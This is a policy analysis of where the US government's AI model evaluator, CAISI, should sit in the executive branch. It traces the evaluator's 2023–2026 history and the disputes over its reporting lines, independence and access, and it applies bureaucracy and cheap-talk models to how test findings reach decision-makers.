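# Where to place a technical AI evaluation body in the executive branch: reporting lines, Cabinet access and independence

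## What a government AI evaluator does and where it can sit

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models and reports what they can do and what risks they pose. It cannot license or ban models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. The United States has a smaller one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards bureau of the Department of Commerce.

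The American evaluator began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most documents about it use the second name, so "CAISI" here refers to the body under all three. Its stated duties have changed little. The main difference between the list in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of June 2025 and the one on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page in November 2026 is that "SI" has replaced "AI".

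CAISI's staff negotiate voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. They compare American models with foreign ones, look for back doors in systems from adversary countries, and help industry write voluntary standards. They also represent the United States abroad, arguing against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. The dispute over where CAISI belongs is mostly about its testing work.

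### From a developer's agreement to a briefing

The government gets access to an American company's nearly finished model through an agreement that the company was free to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first of these agreements, which CAISI announced in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said that the two older partnerships now rest on updated memoranda of understanding. Either side can ordinarily withdraw from a memorandum of this kind. Microsoft explained why it joined in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, saying that government expertise would help it anticipate security risks in ways that build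 public trust.

The company then hands over the model, often in a version no customer will see. NIST explained in its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Developers train the finished product to refuse requests for help with, say, a nerve agent, so testing that version alone would measure how well the refusals hold but not what the model can do once somebody gets around them.

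CAISI's testers give the model tasks in the fields of concern. Specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. The testers do not have much time. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

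An evaluation produces a technical account of the results, which the developer can use to fix the model before launch and officials can use to decide whether they have a problem. The public sees little of this work. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but NIST's list of CAISI's output has entries for only a handful of named models, mostly Chinese. Findings on unreleased American models are therefore shared mainly through briefings. That reliance on briefings grew in June 2026, when White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, as the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported. NIST did later post *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of a Chinese model conducted jointly with the British institute.

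Different users need different things from these findings. White House staff need to know whether to ask a company to wait. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) need to know which attacks a model makes easier, so that defenders can prepare. Export-control officials in Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security decide whether foreigners may have the technology. Members of Congress write laws and approve funding. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to put CAISI into statute, also sees CAISI's evaluations as a toolbox for the regulators of particular industries, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Researchers and buyers of AI systems outside government can use whatever is published.

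In June 2026, several of these users were involved in the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The company showed the government what the model could do and then, at the government's request, limited the launch to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relied on reporting by The Information. Lutnick then warned the company against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's part in the decision as only peripheral.

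### The executive branch in outline

The offices closest to the President make up the Executive Office of the President, which serves him directly. It includes the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Council staff and the Office of Management and Budget (the budget office). These offices advise and coordinate. They are small compared with a department, run few laboratories, and lose much of their senior staff when the President leaves.

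The Cabinet departments have most of the government's people and money. Each is led by a secretary whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss. Inside the departments are bureaus that do specialised work: NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security in Commerce, CISA in Homeland Security, and the NSA in the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). The head of a bureau ordinarily deals with the White House through the secretary, and instructions come down the same way. In the June 2026 order, for example, Trump instructed the Secretary of War to act "through the Director of NSA" and the Secretary of Homeland Security to act "through the Director of CISA". He gave Commerce a smaller role in the same passage. Treasury, War and Homeland Security are to design the testing framework, and they must consult Commerce, through the director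 of NIST, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

Independent agencies, such as NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, are federal bodies outside the departments. They have no secretary to oversee them or speak for them in the Cabinet. Congress has limited the President's power to remove the heads of some independent agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's commissioners but not NASA's administrator.

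Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) sit further out from the center of government. They are laboratories that a contractor runs for a sponsoring agency, as with the nuclear weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which the Department of Energy sponsors. Their scientists work for the contractor, not the civil service, so the limits on pay and hiring are looser. The sponsor writes the contract and provides the money.

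An evaluator could sit in any of these places. Its host is the organisation that houses it and handles its money, staff and legal business. Its reporting line is the chain of officials through whom its head receives instructions and passes findings upward. The line usually runs through the host, but it can run elsewhere. In autumn 2026, CAISI's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office while CAISI stayed in Commerce, according to two former officials quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

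### CAISI's formal chain of command

On paper, CAISI's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the Secretary of Commerce, who reports to the President. The director of NIST is also Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology; slides that NIST (2025) prepared for its advisory committee give both titles to the official then acting in the post. CAISI's director therefore reports to someone who heads a scientific bureau and is also a senior official of the department, with a claim on the Secretary's time.

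The officials CAISI reports through, however, have many other duties. The director of NIST is also responsible for atomic clocks, reference materials and building-safety research, and the Secretary oversees the census, the weather service, patents and trade. A CAISI finding has to seem important enough to each of them in turn to displace something else. Each can also hold it back or return it for more work, and a report may need clearance, meaning review by superiors or the White House, before it leaves the agency.

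Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting head of CAISI since July 2026, when Chris Fall resigned after three months as its director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). This removes one person from the reporting chain, but it also means that nobody's sole job is to press CAISI's case with the director of NIST.

In this arrangement, CAISI lacks assured Cabinet access, meaning the ability to put findings before department heads and the President's advisers while a decision is still open. Its formal route to other departments and the White House runs through the Secretary of Commerce. CAISI's staff also meet other agencies directly, for example in the TRAINS Taskforce, but that is a working group of experts, not the meeting where a Treasury secretary and a chief of staff decide whether a model is released.

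### What placement trades

CAISI's findings matter only through somebody else's decision, for example when an adviser asks for a delay, an export-control official writes a restriction or a developer repairs a flaw. Unlike a licensing agency, CAISI cannot withhold a licence from a developer who ignores it. Trump wrote into the June order that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Transformer observed that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A finding therefore has to reach the people responsible before they decide, and they have to believe it enough to accept the drawbacks of acting on it, which they will not do if they take it for lobbying.

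The usual example is Anthropic's model Fable. The authorities reportedly raised no objection when the company announced the release, then forced it to take the model offline after launch. CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, the results had little influence on the outcome, which advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders fought over. This is a journalists' reconstruction of private meetings, and quiet technical influence is hard to see from outside. Still, no one in the published accounts says a CAISI finding settled the question.

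An evaluator needs access to be heard, and the right host can provide it. Whether it is believed depends more on independence, because officials and companies discount a result if they think someone dictated it. Access and independence are worth little without capacity, which means money, skilled staff, secure facilities and developers willing to hand over their models. Staff are hard to get, partly because the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, as OSTP director Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

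These three goods trade off against each other, depending on where the evaluator sits. Near the President, it would gain access and perhaps money, but critics quoted by ABC News feared that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. In a security agency, it would have classified networks and staff who know how to attack computers, but it would probably publish less. The Hindustan Times reported analysts' view that companies might change their release plans if they feared that national-security officials would judge a model risky and slow it down. Because testing is voluntary, the evaluator needs developers' trust. If they stopped sending models with the safeguards off, it would miss some of what those models can do. Outside the departments, it would have more distance from political superiors but would need another way into policy meetings.

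More independence does not always mean equally less access. A reputation for independence can help an evaluator gain access, because an official in a dispute may want an account that both sides will accept. Like CAISI, Britain's institute has no regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence in its government than CAISI has in Washington. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. That access may explain the institute's influence, but so may its money and staff, which are several times CAISI's.

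### Independent from whom

The Associated Press called CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in the same story that described its officials' new line to the White House. "Independent" means little unless the writer says from whom, and there are at least four possible answers.

CAISI depends partly on the developers whose models it tests. It tests American models before release only when companies bring them, which gives its staff a reason to be gentle with a company that might stop. It also recruits from these companies, which is hard to avoid when so few people have the skills. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, once led model alignment at OpenAI, the work of making models behave as their makers intend. Moving CAISI to another department would do little to reduce this dependence, while a legal right of access to models would do more.

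Independence from the host department is a separate matter. Commerce exists to promote growth and opportunity, and that aim can conflict with a finding that an American company's best product is dangerous. A host can influence an evaluator's work without falsifying results, by leaving posts empty or delaying reports. CAISI's own duties also include some of Commerce's aims, such as ensuring American dominance of international standards.

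The evaluator could also sit inside an agency that uses its findings. This gives it a guaranteed reader, but puts the same person in charge of both the evaluations and the decisions based on them. An export-control official who has already decided to restrict a model, or a colleague who has promised the company a release date, would want results that support that choice. The June order creates this arrangement for cyber risk. The director of the NSA determines which models count as "covered", using a classified benchmarking process that the NSA helps to run. CAISI partly shares the problem in its current location because the export-control bureau is also in the Commerce Department, which named the bureau as one of CAISI's partners in 2025.

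The last source of pressure is the President. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, even though he reported to the White House only through NIST and the Secretary of Commerce. Those layers slow a finding on its way up, but they did not protect the person who would have signed it. Protection from dismissal also differs from findings independence, which is the legal freedom to choose methods and release results without a superior's approval, and a statute could grant either without the other. A move that increases one kind of independence can reduce another. Transferring CAISI to OSTP would separate it from Commerce's commercial aims but put it directly under the President's staff. In a contractor-run laboratory, the scientists would no longer be on the government payroll, but the sponsoring agency would decide whether to renew their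 contract.

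## The American evaluator's place in NIST, 2023 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of work already under way at NIST. In January 2023 NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. That October, in Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, to write guidelines for safe AI and develop benchmarks for harmful capabilities, including those useful in cyberattacks. Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute within days.

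NIST had several advantages as a host. It does not regulate, so a company could show it an unreleased model without exposing the model to an official who could punish the company. Its staff had written technical standards with industry for decades and were used to publishing methods that others could check. Raimondo could also set up the institute there without waiting for Congress, but because no law established it, a later Secretary could rename or redirect it just as easily.

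The institute's early output was what one would expect from a measurement bureau. The news list NIST kept for it includes draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks, a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute, and the launch of an international network of similar bodies.

### What the new name changed

Lutnick used this freedom in June 2025 to drop "safety" from the body's name. Administration officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk, and Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also describes a change of focus. The body's work changed less, and Obernolte said it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. But Lutnick did make CAISI industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and its staff renegotiated the older agreements with developers to match his instructions.

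In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, quoted that instruction to Lutnick a year later.

CAISI's published evaluations came to focus mainly on Chinese models. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. It also reported security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised this research in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) for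 helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Reports like these suited the administration, so they are weak evidence that CAISI was free to publish, and it was still unknown what would happen to an unwelcome finding about an American model.

### A director and an announcement withdrawn

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but he was out within days. Accounts differ on who decided this. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Commerce had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, and a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times also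 described a White House request, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

These versions can be reconciled, since a department can carry out a White House wish and present it as its own choice. More reporting supports the White House version, though most of it comes from anonymous sources. Either way, it is hard to blame NIST, because the President's staff can push out an appointee in any department and could remove a director working in the White House even more easily. Fall looked like a politically safer choice, having run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

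On 5 May CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By 11 May the announcement page showed an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and the link later led to CAISI's own site. Reuters checked the removal itself, but the explanation comes from unnamed people, who told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the page taken down while they finished an executive order on AI. One person gave Axios' *AI+ Government* a similar account.

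CAISI's placement probably played some part. Its staff were publicising a testing programme while White House officials were drafting an order that would put other agencies in charge of one. If CAISI had been close to the drafting, its director would presumably have known to wait. But moving CAISI would not have made it freer to refuse the instruction. The withdrawal did not end pre-release testing. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, though possibly through another office.

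### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

Section 3 of the text issued by the White House covers the testing of advanced models. Trump gave the lead to the secretaries of the Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA). They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult, but not defer to, the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the President's assistant for science and technology, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST).

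The lead officials must set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and Trump assigned "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The director is to consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. Neither the Secretary of Commerce nor the director of NIST is on this second list, although this step is the most important one.

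What the NSA director determines is less clear than most summaries suggest. The sentence on the director's role follows one clause about setting the threshold and another about sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". BGR read it as the final decision on when a model counts as covered, while Senator Ted Budd read it as the decision on when to share assessments. Read most literally, it has the NSA director set the threshold. A separate provision lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model meets the threshold, but it doesn't name an office. CAISI could conceivably do that job, but nobody is required to assign it to CAISI.

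Trump confined section 3 to cyber capabilities, so CAISI kept its work on biological and chemical weapons. Section 3 was still a large change from 2023, when Biden put Commerce and NIST in charge of benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, with other departments helping. Trump put security agencies and the Treasury in charge of the cyber benchmarks and left Commerce and NIST to advise.

*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called the executive order signed in June "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. BGR found two notable differences. The drafters cut the government's access before release from 90 days to 30, and they replaced "the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology" with the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director.

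The insertion looks like a demotion for NIST, since its director now needs the Secretary's agreement to speak. It may only have made the wording consistent, because the drafters also refer to the NSA and CISA through their secretaries. It may even have helped NIST, because a Cabinet member can get meetings that a bureau chief cannot. It put one more person between CAISI's testers and the discussion, but in both versions the testers could only advise indirectly.

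The order is better evidence than the Burns affair that CAISI's location matters. Officials who want a classified process for judging cyberattack capabilities have good reason to turn to the NSA, but that does not explain why the order lists the Treasury first. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive. An unnamed source told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent as "a sober actor". He had no testing laboratory behind him and seems to have gained his role through his standing with the President's circle.

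### The halt to publication

Around a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross is not in CAISI's formal chain of command. According to the same report, some officials resented his growing role in model testing and thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, replied that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and that "the entire administration is working closely together".

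The instruction is known from unnamed sources, and the lawmakers who later protested cited press reports of it. Budd addressed his 30 June letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, but not to Lutnick. He evidently thought the White House had made the decision and could reverse it.

The halt was not complete. On 23 July NIST posted the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model. The testers set it a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyberattacks. Britain's involvement may help explain why this report appeared. The report also concerned a Chinese competitor and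 reflected fairly well on American models, so it does not show that CAISI could publish an awkward finding about an American company.

The case for secrecy is reasonable, but it is stronger for test methods and thresholds than for everything CAISI publishes. A public account of what a model can do may tell attackers which one to use, and a developer who knows the exact threshold can train a model to score just below it. Trump's order classified the benchmarking process. However, the Kimi K3 report disclosed detailed cyber results without giving readers a way to repeat the attacks. The security argument is weaker still for studies of censorship, which Khanna complained no longer appeared in CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models.

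CAISI's location in NIST did not cause the halt, and it probably explains why CAISI was sharing results at all. As a civilian body, CAISI could share them with researchers and the public, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this would be unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. But CAISI had no legal right to publish over a senior official's objection.

### Mythos and Fable

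The decision to restrict Anthropic's models is the hardest episode to explain by distance alone, because CAISI's own department made it. On 12 June Commerce used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including access by the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours. Commerce let a group of trusted partners return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. These dates come from the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which five Democrats sent to senior officials in August.

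Lutnick signed the order to Anthropic. CAISI's director reported to him through one other person, and the export-control bureau was in the same department. If being in the right department were enough to give an evaluator influence, CAISI should have had influence in this case.

Accounts from unnamed sources suggest that the decision was made mostly outside the evaluator. Amazon had taken its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. According to Transformer, Politico listed Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the head of the export-control bureau and three White House aides among those who weighed in on the response. Fall was not on the list, though he had reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, apparently after the controls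 had taken effect. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

CAISI's tests may also not have measured the problem that worried officials. The senators wrote that officials later described the security concern as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards in limited circumstances. CAISI often tests models with their safeguards reduced or removed. If it tested Fable that way, the results would have helped officials judge how much harm a jailbreak could do, but not whether this one was serious. Transformer noted that the safety documents Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have passed on findings privately.

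A White House official defended the decision in Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026), saying, "Our number one priority is innovation but our hands were tied." Axios attributed much of the breakdown to bad personal relations, while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem. With relations that poor, a technical finding might have had little influence, whichever office issued it.

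A position closer to the President would have given Fall a better chance to speak before the order went out, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone took his advice. Cairncross already worked in the White House and was still losing influence to Treasury Secretary Bessent. According to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had been too slow.

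### A second director leaves

On 20 July Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesperson, confirmed to Axios that Fall had resigned (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Khanna later referred to reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, although elsewhere in the same letter he wrote that Fall had resigned. The department's named spokesperson is the better source on this point. Fall's reason for resigning is not known. He may have been frustrated, since the withdrawn announcement, the publication halt and the Fable dispute all happened during his tenure, but that is a guess. His departure is therefore weak evidence on whether NIST was the wrong host.

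According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce spokesperson said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would "continue to oversee CAISI" and also become its acting director. This improved CAISI's formal position. Section 3 requires Commerce to give its advice through the NIST director, so CAISI's head now had the consulting role that Trump had not given to CAISI itself. But Raman also had to run the rest of NIST. Khanna cited reports that a permanent director would not be nominated for several more weeks. The Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

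### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day staff went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Those present could not scan or photograph it and afterwards had to work largely from memory. They agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

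The framework's known contents come from people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national-security risks and are closed, meaning that the developer does not release them for others to download and run. The framework does not clearly define the capabilities or the risks. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, officials must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product.

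CAISI's role is not public. Axios' sources said that various administration officials would review models, with no single office in charge. Transformer mentioned reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" role but did not describe it. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI's staff could run many of the tests while people elsewhere decide what to do about the results. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that in September companies were still asking who would have access to their models and who would review them. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

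The framework also excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Several of the Chinese systems that CAISI has tested are open, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 as an open model too. The framework therefore does not cover CAISI's best-known public work, and CAISI needs other grounds for continuing that work.

Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The order does not require officials to publish the framework. Keeping it private particularly disadvantages CAISI, because if officials ignored or overruled its testers, neither Congress nor the companies could point to a written procedure that the officials had broken.

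### Questions from Congress

By August, lawmakers of both parties had asked about CAISI. On 3 August, two months after the order, the five senators wrote to the secretaries of State, Treasury and Commerce, the White House chief of staff, the director of OSTP and the National Cyber Director. The senators could not tell who was responsible, so they asked all six to say within 30 days which agencies and officials evaluate models and which decide whether to restrict them. They also asked specifically about CAISI.

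Khanna wrote to Lutnick alone ten days later. He asked the Secretary to justify the departures of both directors, the removal of the testing announcement and the block on reports, and gave him until 1 September. He also asked whether CAISI would continue testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, as the administration's own plan had directed. The complaint was awkward for Lutnick because it implied that CAISI had stopped doing something the President wanted. Lutnick was formally responsible for CAISI, but if the reporting is right, the instruction to stop publishing reports had come from the White House, so Khanna was asking the wrong person about them.

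### How far CAISI was sidelined

CAISI kept working through all this. Two people familiar with its role told Transformer that testing and research continued as before, and the Wall Street Journal's sources said its staff were still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies. In June OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told reporters that it was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI's praise is informed, since it has worked with CAISI for longer than most, but it is also self-interested, because a developer may well prefer a familiar tester without legal powers to a security agency that could delay a launch.

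CAISI also has support inside the administration. Kratsios told the House in July that it could use more resources, FedScoop reported, and at another hearing he backed writing it into law. It is less clear what he wants CAISI to do. In July he spoke of "the important work of testing and evaluation" and the need to recruit people for it, but at the other hearing he said CAISI should concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. If CAISI is mainly a standards body, the June order took little from it, and NIST is a natural place for it. But if its main job is to warn officials about dangerous models, it had no reliable way to reach them in the summer of 2026. The move that autumn to have its staff report informally to a White House office looks like an attempt to fix that.

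## How a reporting line changes what a decision-maker hears

An informal line to the White House should help CAISI if its problem is distance from decision-makers, because each official between a tester and a presidential adviser can fail to pass on what the tester found. But the people in the chain also have their own aims and careers, which affect what they report. Economists and political scientists have modelled both effects. Under some of their assumptions, a shorter line makes advice less candid, and adding an official in the middle can improve the advice.

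### Loss by layers

A CAISI finding meant for the President passes through CAISI's director, the director of NIST and the Secretary of Commerce. Suppose each official passes on 90% of what he or she receives. With three officials, 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would reach the President. While Arvind Raman holds both director posts, there are only two officials in the chain, so 81% would. If CAISI's director briefed the President in person, 90% would.

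The 90% figure is hypothetical, but the idea is old. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied bureaucracies, compared the chain to the game of whispering down the lane and expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, also expected errors to accumulate rather than cancel out, because officials are partly self-interested and distort what they relay. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

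Honest officials lose information too, because each has to shorten a report for a busier reader. Downs later warned that repeated condensing by many officials causes significant distortion, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6*. In the joint British and American tests, for example, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. One official could shorten this to "it can break into a company network" and another to "it usually fails". Both summaries would be accurate, but they would lead a Cabinet secretary to different decisions.

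The formula probably undercounts the people involved, because a secretary's deputies and lawyers also handle reports on their way up. In federal departments, the average number of deputies per assistant secretary rose from 1.4 in the 1960s to 5.8 in the 1990s, according to figures cited in Brookings' *Big Bureaucracy*. The formula also treats every part of a report as equally important, although cutting one sentence that contains a warning may matter more than cutting 27% of the report if that 27% is padding.

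The formula also leaves out anything the people in the middle add. A director of NIST might spot a flaw in a test, or know which detail an export-control official needs. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* describes a trade-off in which a larger organisation gathers more information but transmits it less reliably, so the best number of layers is not necessarily the smallest.

Downs thought that duplicate channels, and ways around the middle of a hierarchy, looked wasteful but were necessary because senior officials could use them to check for distortion in the official channel. If each official has a 90% chance of passing on a particular warning, it has a 73% chance of getting through a chain of three. Adding a second chain of three raises the chance that at least one delivers it to 93%, slightly better than the 90% from cutting the original chain to one person. That holds only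 if the two chains fail independently, which they won't if both end at the same chief of staff.

### Ratings that an adviser can believe

Information can also be lost when only one person reports the facts to the decision-maker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. If the two want different things, the sender reports the truth only roughly. The closer their preferences, the more informative the report can be.

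To apply this to AI testing, suppose a number between 0 and 1 represents how dangerous an AI model is, with every value equally likely beforehand. The testers know the number, but the adviser who decides how tightly to restrict the release does not. The adviser also chooses on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants the restriction to equal the danger. The testers are more cautious and want it higher by an amount b, their bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the restriction chosen and the one it wanted, as in the quadratic example in lecture slides from Columbia University. The testers cannot prove their number, and they face no penalty for a false report.

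The adviser could not trust an exact number. If the adviser took reports at face value, testers with a bias of 0.05 would report a model at 0.40 as 0.45. The adviser would learn to adjust the reports down, and the testers would then add more. In an extreme case from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm that asks job applicants whether they are good employees learns nothing because they all say yes.

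A few broad ratings can still be believable. The adviser responds to each rating with the midpoint of the range it covers. For the ratings to be believable, testers whose AI model sits exactly on the border between two ranges must have no preference between the adviser's responses to the two neighboring ratings. This requires each range to be wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ratings and the narrowest range has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b. This total must equal 1 because the ranges fill the scale from 0 to 1. Since w must be positive, the maximum number of ratings is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

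| Testers' bias b | Most ratings possible | Range of danger each rating covers | Adviser's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | low 0–0.13, medium 0.13–0.47, high 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 2 | low 0–0.20, high 0.20–1 | 0.10, 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 1 | a single rating for everything | 0.50 |

With a bias of 0.05, three ratings give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, while four give 1.2, so the testers can use at most three ratings. At the border between "low" and "medium", 0.13, the testers want a restriction of 0.18, which is halfway between the adviser's responses to those two ratings. With a bias of 0.15, "high" covers four-fifths of the scale, so the adviser responds in the same way to a mildly worrying model and a catastrophic one. With a bias of 0.25, even two ratings give exactly 1 rather than less than 1, so the adviser ignores the testers and chooses 0.50 every time.

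The ranges are reversed for a sender who wants lighter restrictions than the adviser, as a Secretary of Commerce might. With the same bias of 0.05, "high" covers only the top 13% of the scale, and "low" covers the bottom 53%. The adviser should take an alarm from Commerce very seriously but learn little from its reassurance. The same test result can therefore carry different weight depending on who delivers it, and a shorter reporting line will not help if the remaining sender's aims are just as far from the adviser's.

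Real evaluators are in a better position than these assumptions imply. They can show their logs, a second laboratory can repeat their work, and they risk their reputation if they exaggerate. But the more secret the methods and results are, the less of this evidence an adviser can check, and the more the adviser has to rely on the evaluators' word.

### Yes-men

Prendergast's (1993) *A Theory of "Yes Men"* explains why employees may tell a boss what she already thinks, even when she wants the truth. In the set-up, as described in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate some quantity. An employee can measure it, more accurately with more effort, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever know more about the quantity than these two estimates, she can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to hers. An employee who has some idea of her estimate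 therefore gains by moving towards it.

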